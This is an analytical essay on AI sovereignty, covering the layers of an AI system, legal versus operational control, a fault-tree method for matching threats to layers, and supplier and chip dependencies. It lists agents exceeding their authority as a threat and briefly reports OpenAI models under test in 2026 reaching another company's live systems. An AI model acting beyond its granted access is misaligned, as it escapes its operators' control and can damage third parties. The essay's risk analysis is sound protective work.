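# Which layers of an AI system to control under a given threat model

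## The parts of an AI system and what it means to control them

Governments, hospitals, banks and manufacturers increasingly run part of their work on artificial intelligence that other organisations build, host and update. This exposes them to several kinds of harm. A supplier can cut off a customer, a foreign court can order a supplier to hand over records, an intruder can alter a model, and a program with overly broad permissions can do something nobody asked for. No single purchase guards against all of these, because an AI system has many parts, often with different owners, and each harm arises through only some of them.

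Policy writers call an AI system the "AI stack" and its parts "layers". One workable division has six layers: compute, data, models, identity, deployment and governance. Following a single request through a working system is the easiest way to see what each layer contains.

### One request through a hospital's assistant

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI assistant, and a doctor asks it to summarise a patient's kidney results and book a follow-up scan.

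The doctor first signs in through the hospital's identity provider, a service that checks who a user or program is. It verifies her password and a code from her phone, then issues a credential, a short-lived digital pass. The records system accepts any valid pass from that provider without making its own check on her, so whoever runs the provider in effect decides who gets in.

The assistant then assembles a prompt, the text the model will receive. It contains the doctor's question, standing instructions from the hospital, and the lab values the software has fetched from the patient's record. The software sends the prompt to wherever the model runs, which may be in the hospital's basement or in another country.

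The model consists of weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and software to run them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Running a trained model to get an answer or an action is called inference. Chips in a data centre combine the prompt, in numerical form, with the weights and produce the answer a fragment of a word at a time, without changing the weights. The hospital may rent inference from a company that keeps its weights private, or use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, subject to the licence.

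To book the scan, the model outputs a structured request, which ordinary software passes to the radiology calendar. A model that acts through software tools is an AI agent. The agent also needs a credential, either its own or the doctor's, and that credential's permissions limit the damage the agent can do by mistake.

Last, the system writes a log of who asked, what the model received and returned, and which tool ran. The hospital needs the log to reconstruct how an error happened. The log also contains a second copy of patient information, stored wherever the system's settings specify.

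The doctor never sees the management system, the software that starts, stops, configures and updates everything else. Nor does she see the contract with the supplier, or the laws that bind the supplier's parent company. The six layers sort all this as follows:

- Compute: the chips, the data centre around them, and the power and network links they need.
- Data: patient records, prompts and logs, as well as the material that went into training.
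- Models: the weights and the software that runs them.
- Identity: the accounts and credentials of people, programs and agents, and the service that issues them.
- Deployment: the installation, configuration, updating and monitoring of the system, including the tools an agent can call.
- Governance: ownership of the supplier, the contract, the applicable law, and the hospital's own rules about who may approve what.

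The borders are partly a matter of convention. A log is data, for instance, but a deployment setting decides where it goes.

### Legal control and operational control

Legal control over a layer is the recognised right to decide over it, through ownership, contract or law. Operational control is the practical ability to run, change, inspect or stop it without anyone else's help. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) makes much the same distinction between legal and operational "sovereignty". It defines operational sovereignty as the ability to observe a system's state, decide what to do, check the decision and carry it out. An operator can own all its machines and still lack this ability if it relies on outside providers to monitor them or make changes.

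A ministry might own a data centre outright but pay a foreign company to administer it. If the company's engineers hold the administrator passwords and its management system installs updates from abroad, the ministry keeps only one part of operational control, the ability to stop the service by cutting the power. It needs the company's cooperation to change a setting, restart the service or find out what the last update did. If the company leaves, the ministry keeps the building and the chips but loses the service, at least until it finds people who can take over the machines.

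Something close to this arrangement is being built in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* reports that the chips in the Stargate UAE data centre probably belong to G42, an Emirati AI company, and that OpenAI will use them. It projects a capital cost of $37.9 billion by early 2028. The UAE's national-security adviser controls G42. G42 is paying for the buildings, and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the site, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as the first under a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". Even if G42 owns the chips, what it could do with the site if both operators withdrew would depend on who held the administrator credentials and the management system.

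The split predates computing. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) gives the political scientist Stephen Krasner's example of the nineteenth-century Ottoman Empire, whose rulers were the undisputed legal owners of their lands while foreign lenders controlled the customs income.

Someone can also have operational control without the legal right to use it. A contractor's administrator who can open any patient file has operational control over data that he has no right to read. A review of only contracts and title deeds would miss him.

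### How weakness in one layer affects the others

Cruzes also claims that compromised control at any layer "propagates upward" and limits control at the layers above, even if those layers are sound. Cruzes's layers are physical infrastructure, monitoring, coordinated control and execution, which do not match the six exactly, but the same reasoning applies. In Cruzes's example, an export restriction prevents a region from buying advanced optical components. The region's control system is entirely local and its software is intact, but there is not enough network for it to manage. Likewise, a hospital that owns its model's weights cannot run the model once it has lost access to chips.

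Cruzes makes this engineering argument in a tutorial and offers no measurements for it. He works for Ciena, which makes optical network equipment, but wrote in a personal capacity. The argument seems right, with two qualifications. First, a weak lower layer does not always expose everything above it. For example, whoever runs a storage server can delete an encrypted file but cannot read it without the key. Second, a compromise at a higher layer can also affect the layers below it. Someone who steals an administrator's credential can shut down chips that the hospital owns and keeps in a locked room.

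A different picture comes from Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*. The two authors, both at the consultancy Accenture, score a country on four "pillars": data (D), compute (C), model autonomy (M) and normative alignment (N), the last meaning that systems reflect local languages and values. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the overall index is a weighted sum:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, with weights that add up to 1.

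Model autonomy has its own formula, M = min{1, 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C}, where x is spending on models, a is how productive that spending is, and θ measures how far data (D) and compute (C) reinforce each other. The paper says that control over models is hard to achieve if either data or compute lags. But in the formula, enough spending on models brings M close to 1 even when C is zero and the last term vanishes. If all pillars are weighted equally, a country with near-perfect scores on the other three and no compute would score about 0.75 overall, even though its compute supplier could switch everything off.

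Singh and Sengupta built the index to help a planner divide a budget, and an average may be good enough for that. The average is a poor guide to whether a particular attack or cut-off would succeed, because that depends more on the weakest layer the threat can reach.

### What people mean by "sovereign AI"

Most public debate about these dependencies uses the term "sovereign AI", which Nvidia, a company that sells the chips, did much to spread. In late 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of a recognition that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI", as quoted in CNAS's *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024). He repeated the message at a summit of governments in Dubai in February 2024. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's report of that event, describes sovereign AI as a country's ownership of its data and of the intelligence it produces. A later copy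 of the post on Nvidia's site replaces "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country".

In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of AI sovereignty to earlier contests over the internet. In a 2010 white paper, China set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty", meaning state control over information, while Europe's "digital sovereignty" covered choice and agency for society as a whole. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, calls sovereign AI an offshoot of digital sovereignty and defines it as a policy of placing AI models, infrastructure and data in domestic hands. The difference, he says, was that governments had begun to build and buy the technology as well as regulate it.

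AI sovereignty still has no agreed definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates "harder" notions, which require every component to be domestic, from "softer" ones, in which a government keeps some strategic control over its dependencies. The hard version is out of reach for almost every country. Tanner and colleagues therefore define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions. The US government's version stresses possession. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser says that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology, and offers American infrastructure on the terms "They build it; it's yours." Consensus Drift's newsletter essay *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* advises reading this offer as a promise about where the equipment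 sits and who operates it, not as a promise of autonomy.

Sovereignty is defined loosely enough that governments use it to justify opposing policies. Huynh points out that the European Union invokes it to keep foreign cloud providers away from sensitive work, while Malaysia invokes it to host both Amazon's and Alibaba's data centres, so that neither the United States nor China can cut it off alone. Malaysia's policy protects it against losing service, but may expose data to compelled disclosure under two foreign legal systems instead of one.

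The CNAS index, the best count of sovereign AI projects, had reached 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, but it provides little information about who controls them. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* defines the criteria for inclusion as government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. A project can meet all of these criteria even if a foreign supplier holds every administrator password.

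### Other lists of layers, and the case for identity

Published lists of layers differ in length and in what they leave out. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, divides the stack into hardware, software and applications, and adds five elements that apply throughout the technology's life cycle: talent, capital, research, governance and security. The table shows CSET's list beside those of Tanner and colleagues and of Singh and Sengupta.

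| Layer | Tanner and colleagues | CSET | Singh and Sengupta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Minerals, energy, water, chips, cloud platforms, networks | Chips, physical compute, networking, energy | Chips, servers, sovereign cloud |
| Data | Data assets | Data | Data |
| Models | Software frameworks and standards; models and training capacity | Models | Model autonomy |
| Identity | No entry | No entry (perhaps part of "security") | No entry |
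| Deployment | Applications and deployment | Applications | No pillar, though the text discusses updates and monitoring |
| Governance | Regulatory frameworks | Governance | Normative alignment, in part |
| Outside the six | Talent and research | Talent, capital, research | None |

The lists probably omit identity because they are meant to show where a country should invest and where markets are dangerously concentrated, and sign-in software hardly looks like a strategic industry next to chip fabrication. Someone who starts from a threat looks instead for the points where an outsider can interfere. Identity is one of these, and it can fail while everything else works. A hospital may own its servers, store its own records and run a downloaded model, and still have to stop work because a foreign identity provider has suspended its accounts. An intruder with a forged credential can collect patient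 files from a records system that is working as designed.

There is a case for listing identity separately, even though it can fairly be described as deployed software in engineering terms, because control over updates does not give a hospital the power to issue or revoke credentials. Agents strengthen that case, since each one acts with whatever permissions its credential carries.

### How a government's position differs from a company's

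Stanford HAI observes that sovereignty for private organisations often means operational control: running AI on their own premises, avoiding dependence on one vendor, and keeping hold of data and models. A company exercises this control mostly through contracts, technical architecture and its choice of supplier. A government can use these too, and can also change the law, fund a domestic industry or bargain with another state. Singh and Sengupta say that only governments hold the formal authority to enforce AI sovereignty.

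That kind of authority gives only limited control over systems that someone else runs. Huynh gives the example of India, which in February 2026 required large platforms to use automated tools against unlawful material, including child sexual abuse material. The BBC later reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements in India directing users to such material. The government ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content within a day of the report, but Meta ran the review system that had let the advertisements through.

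Tanner and colleagues list contractual safeguards among the remedies for dependence on a cloud provider, but warn that they may not hold under geopolitical stress. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* recounts that the company could not screen users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that day. Those cut off reportedly included Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was evaluating the models. As a customer, the institute was no better placed than a private firm, although the British government could take the matter up with the US government. A public hospital is in much the same position, since it ordinarily has only the means of a company even though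 the state owns it.

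## Working from a threat to the layers that must be controlled

A hospital cannot control every layer of its AI system, and which layers it should control depends on the threat. *How to Create a Path to Real AI Sovereignty* (Lboukili, 2026) compares two organisations. One runs a closed model on domestic machines and meets every data-residency rule, but must delete the model if the vendor ends the licence. The other rents a foreign cloud, but holds its own encryption keys and audit records, has assessed the model's behaviour itself, and employs people who could move the system elsewhere. Lboukili, a security strategist, thinks the second organisation has more control. That seems right if the threat is a vendor changing its terms. It is much less clear if the threat is a foreign court order, because the cloud operator's machines ordinarily handle the records in readable form while the model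 processes them, even if the organisation holds the keys to the stored copies.

The war in Ukraine is a higher-stakes example. In *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) credit Microsoft and Google with threat intelligence and cloud support that helped keep essential services running under Russian attack. Ukraine's dependence on these companies would have been the weak point if the threat had been a US government order to cut off their support. Maathuis and Cools therefore want Ukraine to have infrastructure that can run at least partly without connections to its allies.

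### Six threats and the actors behind them

A threat model states who might act, what power they have, what they would act on and what harm would follow. Six threats cover most of what worries organisations that depend on AI built by others:

- Withdrawal: a supplier, or a government acting through it, ends or restricts access.
- Compelled disclosure: a government orders whoever holds data to hand it over.
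- Tampering: someone makes an unauthorised change to data, a model or software that alters what the system does.
- Theft: someone copies data, weights or credentials without permission.
- An agent exceeding its authority: an AI agent uses its tools to do something that nobody entitled to approve it has approved.
- Unwanted terms or behaviour: the supplier uses its contractual rights to raise the price, narrow the permitted uses or change how the model behaves.

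Withdrawal and disclosure need different remedies, though political debate often treats them as one threat. A copy of the model in the hospital's basement protects well against withdrawal, but it does not protect patient records already stored in a foreign cloud. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) separates the two threats and argues that Washington cannot promise its allies never to do either but could set clear rules for both.

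Theft and compelled disclosure both end with an outsider reading the records. Stronger protection against break-ins may stop a thief, who has to find a way in, without hindering a government, which only needs authority over someone who already has access.

Unwanted terms get less attention, perhaps because they look like ordinary commerce. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build an open search agent, lists price, terms of service and permitted uses among the things an outside model provider can change. Even a powerful customer can face terms it finds unacceptable, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

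The actors are foreign governments, the home government, suppliers, criminals and insiders. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists what governments and companies can do. Governments can restrict exports of chips and chipmaking tools, control access to cloud computing, screen investment, and impose sanctions on firms and their customers. Companies allocate scarce capacity, write licences, design technical interfaces and choose which customers and countries to support.

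Criminals have none of these powers and must steal a credential, trick an employee or exploit a software flaw. States also use these methods when an order would be impossible or too visible. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a catalogue of risks from the credentials that programs use, cites Silk Typhoon, a foreign intelligence operation that has targeted the keys to AI systems since 2024.

Home governments belong on the list because moving records to a domestic data centre puts those records more firmly within the home government's power. A newspaper has more reason to care about this than a ministry. Insiders belong on the list too, because local hosting does not exclude them. A hospital that runs its model on its own machines reduces the number of outsiders who can see a record, but its administrators may still be able to read it. *DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026), a design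 for spreading inference across machines with different owners, says that any privacy claim must name the actors it protects against.

The six threats do not include war damage or accidents. In 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon's cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Sovereign 2.0* (Stark and Wilkie, 2026) uses the incident to argue that a cloud region is a physical place that people can hit. For the customer, the effect resembles withdrawal, except that negotiation will not restore the service sooner.

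### The method in six steps

The procedure below combines the standard security properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability) with fault-tree analysis, an engineering technique that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. No published standard sets out the whole procedure.

1. Name the asset and the loss the organisation can tolerate.
2. Name the actor and its power.
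3. List every party that can read, alter or stop the system.
4. Break each harmful path by holding a layer, making it replaceable or accepting the risk.
5. List the residual dependencies, meaning the outside parties that can still read, alter or stop the system.
6. Test the arrangement, and return to step 3 if the test turns up a party that the list missed.

A tolerable loss needs to be stated in measurable terms. The hospital might decide that its doctors can manage for a week without AI summaries, since they can read lab results themselves, but that it can book scans by hand for at most four hours, and that no outsider may ever see an identifiable record. Without limits like these, it cannot judge whether a three-day move to another supplier is fast enough.

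Listing the parties will probably take the most work, because many of them are not the main suppliers. Stark and Wilkie think that in many organisations the largest exposure lies in the services around the main platform, such as monitoring tools that export logs, remote support channels, code hosts and ticketing systems. They offer no measurements, but the company that stores the hospital's logs, for example, can read the patient information in them, even if nobody thinks of it as an AI supplier. The hospital should write down what each party is able to do, what it is permitted to do, and which governments can give it orders.

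Holding a layer means having both legal and operational control of it. A layer is replaceable if the organisation can finish moving to a substitute before the loss exceeds what it can tolerate. For a hospital with a four-hour limit, an identity provider that takes six weeks to replace is not replaceable. Replaceability is a remedy for withdrawal and unwanted terms, but not for disclosure, because changing supplier does not bring back records that the old one has already handed over. The organisation may also accept a risk, provided that someone with the authority to do so accepts it in writing.

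To show the residual dependencies, Kakkad and colleagues usefully note beside each control what it does not establish. Keeping all processing in one region does not protect the data from administrators in that region. Encrypting data in transit does not protect it once the receiving machine has decrypted it. Attested confidential execution, in which the hardware isolates a computation and proves which software it is running, can still have implementation flaws. Most of these caveats identify a party that can still read the data, as required in the fifth step.

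Testing is the last step, but the results may change all the earlier ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, advise organisations to practise moving security-critical work from rented models to open-weight ones that they host at home. Stark and Wilkie recommend keeping evidence of such rehearsals, including how long recovery took and whether suppliers took part. Kakkad and colleagues add that a rule about where data may go must also hold during retries, log collection and emergency fallback. If the hospital's software sends prompts abroad whenever the local machines are busy, an audit done when they are not busy will not find the problem.

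### How each security property fails

*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2004) names three security objectives. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that people can reach and use it when they need to. Withdrawal compromises availability, compelled disclosure compromises confidentiality, and tampering compromises integrity. Theft first compromises confidentiality, but a thief can then use a stolen credential to compromise integrity and availability too. An agent that exceeds its authority usually compromises integrity by booking, deleting or paying for something it should not have.

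Unwanted contract terms fit this scheme badly. The NIST definitions depend on the distinction between authorised and unauthorised acts, and a supplier that changes a model under its contract is authorised to do so. Encryption and access controls therefore do not help, and the customer needs either a better contract or another model.

Fault-tree analysis supplies the rest of the reasoning. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) traces the method to American missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set it out for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst puts the unwanted event, such as "an outsider reads a patient's record", at the top of a page and writes its possible direct causes beneath it, then the causes of those causes. The analyst joins causes with an OR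 if any one of them is enough, and with an AND if they must all occur together. The finished tree yields minimal cut sets, which PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview* defines as the smallest sets of events that cause the top event if they all occur. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

For confidentiality, every party that can see plaintext (readable, unencrypted data) is a cut set of one, because it can leak the data alone. If three companies each hold a copy of the records, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a given period, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, and a fourth company with the same independent risk would raise it to about 7.8%.

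The same logic applies to integrity, with writers in place of readers. A single unauthorised writer is enough to corrupt a record or a model. The hospital cannot undo a leak, but it can often repair corruption if it notices in time and has kept a clean copy that the intruder could not change.

The service is available only when it has chips, records, a model, a working sign-in and running software, so losing any one of these layers stops it. If each of the five works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all five work at once about 95% of the time. Substitutes within a layer improve availability because the layer fails only when every substitute has failed.

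One purchase can therefore help one property and hurt another. A second cloud supplier gives the hospital another way to keep running, but it also lets another company read the hospital's records. Kakkad and colleagues notice the same effect in single requests, where software that retries a sensitive request on a different machine creates another chance of disclosure.

### Which layers decide each threat

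The table applies this reasoning to the hospital's assistant. A filled cell explains why that layer usually determines whether the threat succeeds. A dash means the layer tends to matter only through another layer. These are judgements about a typical arrangement, and some would change for a different system.

| Threat | Compute | Data | Models | Identity | Deployment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
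| Withdrawal | Nothing runs without chips | The supplier may hold the only usable copy | A supplier can close a rented model | Nobody can sign in | A remote management system can stop local machines | The supplier's home government can order it to stop |
| Compelled disclosure | The operator's machines handle plaintext during inference | Whoever stores records and keys can receive an order | – | – | Support staff and log services are extra readers | Ownership and law determine who can receive an order |
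| Tampering | – | False records produce false answers | Altered weights can pass ordinary checks | An administrator's credential makes its holder a writer | One update can change every machine | – |
| Theft | – | Nobody can recall a copied record | Private weights are files that a thief can copy | A stolen credential opens systems that work as designed | – | – |
| Agent exceeding its authority | – | – | – | The credential's permissions cap what the agent can do | Tool lists, approval steps and a stop control limit its actions | Someone must first define its authority |
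| Unwanted terms or behaviour | – | – | A supplier can change a rented model, but held weights stay the same | – | Refusing an update keeps the old behaviour | The contract settles who may change prices and permitted uses |

Withdrawal is a threat at all six layers, which makes it the most expensive threat to defend against completely. A country that builds its own data centre to guard against a foreign cut-off has dealt with the threat at only one of those layers.

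Control of compute is decisive against only two of the six threats. Yet all six national programmes that Woodward and Rogoyski tabulate, from the UAE's to Kenya's, include data centres, supercomputers or other computing capacity. Those governments may fear withdrawal most, or may want an industry, so this is not necessarily a mistake. But more domestic chips would not protect them against an agent with excessive permissions or a criminal with an administrator's password.

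The row for agents has only three filled cells, and none is in a layer that needs much capital. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached another company's live systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blamed instructions whose boundaries the operators had not reliably enforced. They say any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model.

Counting the filled cells in a column to get a score would repeat the error of Singh and Sengupta's weighted index. An organisation that fears only compelled disclosure can ignore most of the table, but it must meet the requirements in all four cells that apply to it.

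### Three suppliers under one government

The usual advice for guarding against withdrawal is to use more than one supplier. The Brookings report by Tanner and colleagues recommends mapping dependencies layer by layer and diversifying suppliers and partners. Diversifying helps less if the suppliers can all fail for the same reason.

Take three suppliers of the same service, any one of which could keep the hospital running. Suppose that each has a 2% chance of failing in a given period and that the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is

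0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008,

or once in 125,000 periods. Now add a 1% chance that one government, with authority over all three, orders them to stop serving the hospital's country. The service fails if the order comes, or if it does not come and all three fail by themselves:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.010008.

The risk has risen about 1,250-fold, to about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the order. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fourth supplier under the same government would leave the total at 1%.

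The suppliers' locations matter far more than their number. Suppose one of the three moves to a second jurisdiction, whose government has an independent 1% chance of ordering a halt. The probability that both suppliers still under the first government fail is about 0.0104. The probability that the third fails, either by itself or because of its government's order, is about 0.0298. The probability that all three fail is the product of these, roughly 0.0003, or once in about 3,200 periods.

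A local fallback can be much less reliable than a commercial supplier and still be the better choice. If the hospital replaces the third supplier with a downloaded model on its own machines, and that model fails 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to governments or suppliers, total failure occurs about once in 1,900 periods. Adding suppliers in the same jurisdiction does little to protect against withdrawal by government order, though it still protects against bankruptcies and ordinary outages.

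Kakkad and colleagues give the general formula behind the first calculation. If suppliers 1 to k are available with probabilities p₁ to p_k, the chance that at least one is available is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k). They call this an "optimistic bound" when failures share causes. Their examples of shared causes are mostly technical: a common identity provider, a central coordinator, the same software release, the same payment system. Three clouds that rely on one sign-in service can all become unavailable at once, and so can three clouds under one government.

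Reselling can also hide a shared cause. Woodward and Rogoyski report that enterprises using Anthropic's suspended models through different cloud platforms all lost access at the same time in June 2026, because the legal duty fell on the model's developer, not the platforms. They also describe the leading developers as commercially fragile and dependent on continued market confidence, so one financial shock might hit several of them at once.

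Nobody can say how likely a single order covering every supplier is. The June 2026 order named one company, so a hospital with a second American developer on contract would have kept working. The US chip controls of October 2022 are a closer precedent, since they restricted a whole class of advanced semiconductors bound for China, whoever sold them. For models, Woodward and Rogoyski point to reports that other leading American developers have accepted government approval rights over who may use their most advanced systems. If those reports are right, the government has the means to issue a broader order.

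Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably one under the American government and one under the Chinese, since companies in those countries produce the frontier models. They also recommend an open-weight fallback, with the weights stored locally and enough computing capacity to run them, because a government can close a download site as easily as a rented service. They see a flaw in this advice. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models. If it imposed them, a customer that must follow American rules could lose both its American supplier and its Chinese fallback through decisions by the same government. Two jurisdictions are therefore independent only if neither can control what the customer does with the other's product.

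### How published frameworks connect threats and layers

Other work covers much of this subject, but most of it starts from the parts of the system. The military framework by Maathuis and Cools draws on 52 articles, narrowed from 3,860 in a literature search. Its five layers are strategy, governance and assurance, data, AI, and cyber operations with their infrastructure. Four "dimensions" apply to every layer: context, autonomy, stakeholder involvement and risk mitigation.

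Maathuis and Cools name threats including ransomware, espionage, supply-chain attacks, poisoned models and insiders, but they do not say which layer is decisive against each. A defence ministry worried about poisoned training data would find good practice for all five layers but would have to work out which measures matter most. In their Ukrainian case, they explain what each layer would require in wartime but do not show that controlling a layer stopped a particular attack, and they say the framework still needs pilot studies. Their treatment of agents is more usable. They grade autonomy from a human who approves each action, through a human who supervises and can intervene, to full independence, and they want written rules for when the system may act alone.

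Kakkad and colleagues propose judging a sovereign deployment on five dimensions:

- Data custody, which corresponds to the data layer.
- Execution control, which covers compute and much of deployment.
- Model and software provenance, which covers models and the source of updates.
- Operational continuity, which cuts across every layer the service needs.
- Institutional accountability, which belongs to governance.

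The paper does not treat identity as a separate dimension, although it lists remote authentication services among the foreign dependencies that can undermine local hardware. The dimensions work best as headings for the list of readers, writers and stoppers. The paper presents a framework without measurements. It comes from the engineering team of XDC Network, whose blockchain could settle payments in the system the paper describes, but its arithmetic and caveats do not depend on that product.

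Stark and Wilkie come closest to starting from threats. They define four classes: physical disruption, legal compulsion, failure of a supplier or of an outside service that controls the system, and the gradual weakening of cryptography. They also list four ways to lose sovereignty: losing the authority to decide, the ability to operate, evidence of what happened, or control of keys. Including evidence is useful because an organisation without its own logs may never learn of tampering or theft.

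An intruder can copy encrypted records now and wait for a quantum computer able to decrypt them, so the definition of tolerable loss for medical records should include how many years they must stay secret.

Stark and Wilkie's central criterion is that no single provider, jurisdiction or support chain should be able to dictate outcomes in a crisis. In fault-tree terms, no cut set should have only one member. An organisation can come close to meeting this criterion for availability by adding independent substitutes. Meeting it for confidentiality is much harder, because every party that sees plaintext is a cut set of one, and the only remedy is to have fewer such parties. Stark and Wilkie, who are affiliated with both the University of Technology Sydney and the consultancy Accenture, describe their paper as a design analysis and leave testing on real deployments to future work.

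Woodward and Rogoyski link measures to risks, but they do so for states and give each measure one main risk. Domestic inference capacity protects against the revocation of foreign models. Control over data, with the legal power to audit, protects against foreign parties seeing sensitive information. Independent evaluation and a skilled workforce let a state judge what a model can do. Cruzes starts from the layers instead and assigns each one a primary risk. Both formats hide the fact that a layer can serve several purposes. Identity, for example, is decisive for four of the six threats.

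*Sovereign-by-Design A Reference Architecture for AI and Blockchain Enabled Systems* (Esposito, Marchesi and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in giving identity its own layer, with a requirement to avoid lock-in to a foreign identity provider. It also makes a blockchain the basis for audit records in every layer. Working back from a threat would not obviously lead to a blockchain, since a hospital can get tamper-evident logs in simpler ways. CSET maps the motives of national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power onto the stack. Those motives help explain why Singapore funds language models for South-East Asia, but a hospital cannot use them to decide which supplier to replace.

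### Setting priorities without knowing the odds

The 1% in the supplier example is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Governments rarely cut off allied customers, so there are few past cases to count, and their reasons change with each administration. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they generalise from a single episode. They respond to the suggestion that June 2026 was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have demonstrated it. That is plausible, but it does not give a probability. A sceptic could conclude that the exercise makes guesswork look precise.

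Much of the method, however, needs no probabilities. Drawing the tree, finding the cut sets and seeing which have a single member requires only logic and knowledge of who can do what. The supplier calculation does use probabilities, but its conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. If the chance of a common order is 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance of losing all three suppliers is still about 0.1%, more than 100 times the figure for independent failures. Independent failures would become the larger danger only if the order were rarer than once in 125,000 periods.

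Probabilities would be more useful for deciding which paths to break first, but without them an organisation can rank the paths by consequence and by whether it could undo the harm. Ranking by consequence has good precedent, since NIST has federal agencies rate the potential impact of losing each security property as low, moderate or high, based on the harm that would follow and not on how likely the loss is. Reversibility often changes the order. Nobody can make a disclosed medical record secret again, but a government can restore access to a model, as Washington did within three weeks for one of the two suspended models.

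Ranking threats by consequence puts any sufficiently terrible scenario at the top, however far-fetched, and an organisation that followed the ranking literally could spend its whole budget there. As a rough check, it can ask whether the actor already has the legal power or technical access it would need, and whether anyone has used that power before. The answers won't give a percentage, but they are enough to distinguish a government with an export-control statute from a hypothetical conspiracy among chip designers. Outages and stolen credentials are common enough to count, so an organisation should use its existing records to estimate their likelihood.

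NASA's experience is a warning against abandoning quantitative risk analysis. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them home. The result discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis, and NASA relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Stamatelatos and colleagues also say that several likely and almost harmless events, occurring together, are often more dangerous than one rare disaster.

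A hospital could easily leave a contractor's account open after the contract ends and use a log service that keeps full prompts by default. Neither would rank high alone, but together they let a former contractor read patient records. The hospital should therefore rank combinations of events as well as single events.

By these tests, the paths that expose identifiable records should come first for the hospital, because the harm is serious and permanent. Altered lab values come next. The hospital can correct them, but perhaps only after a doctor has acted on them. Losing scan bookings matters after four hours, which justifies a fallback under different control and a regular drill. A week without AI summaries comes last, and the hospital could reasonably spend nothing on that risk.

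## Compute: chips, data centres and how long they run after a cut-off

A hospital that wants a fallback for scan bookings needs chips that keep working after a supplier leaves. How long they work depends on where the supply chain breaks. If the US government stops chip exports to the hospital's country, the accelerators (chips specialised for AI arithmetic) already in the hospital's basement can keep running for years. If the hospital rents its accelerators from an American cloud company, an order from the same government could cut it off within a day.

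### From chip design to electricity

The table goes down the supply chain in order.

| Step | Who can stop supply | Machines already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and their governments | Keep running |
| Fabrication | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan, and governments with power over its tools and customers | Keep running |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and their governments | Keep running |
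| Packaging | TSMC and specialist packaging firms | Keep running |
| Firmware and drivers | The chip designer | Keep running on the installed version, without fixes |
| Servers | Server makers and parts distributors | Keep running until a part fails and there is no spare |
| Data centre | The operator or landlord | Can stop at once |
| Power | The utility, or whoever supplies fuel | Stop when the backup fuel runs out |

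Controls on chip design, fabrication, memory and packaging affect only machines that the customer has yet to receive, but a few companies and governments have great power over these stages. TSMC makes most of the leading American-designed chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. For advanced computing chips, that claim applies worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

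Chip supply can also stall without anyone deciding to stop it. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises press reports of two such risks. One is a staff shortage at the US export-licensing office. The other is Iran's attacks on Qatar's gas facilities, which could disrupt the supply of helium that chipmakers need.

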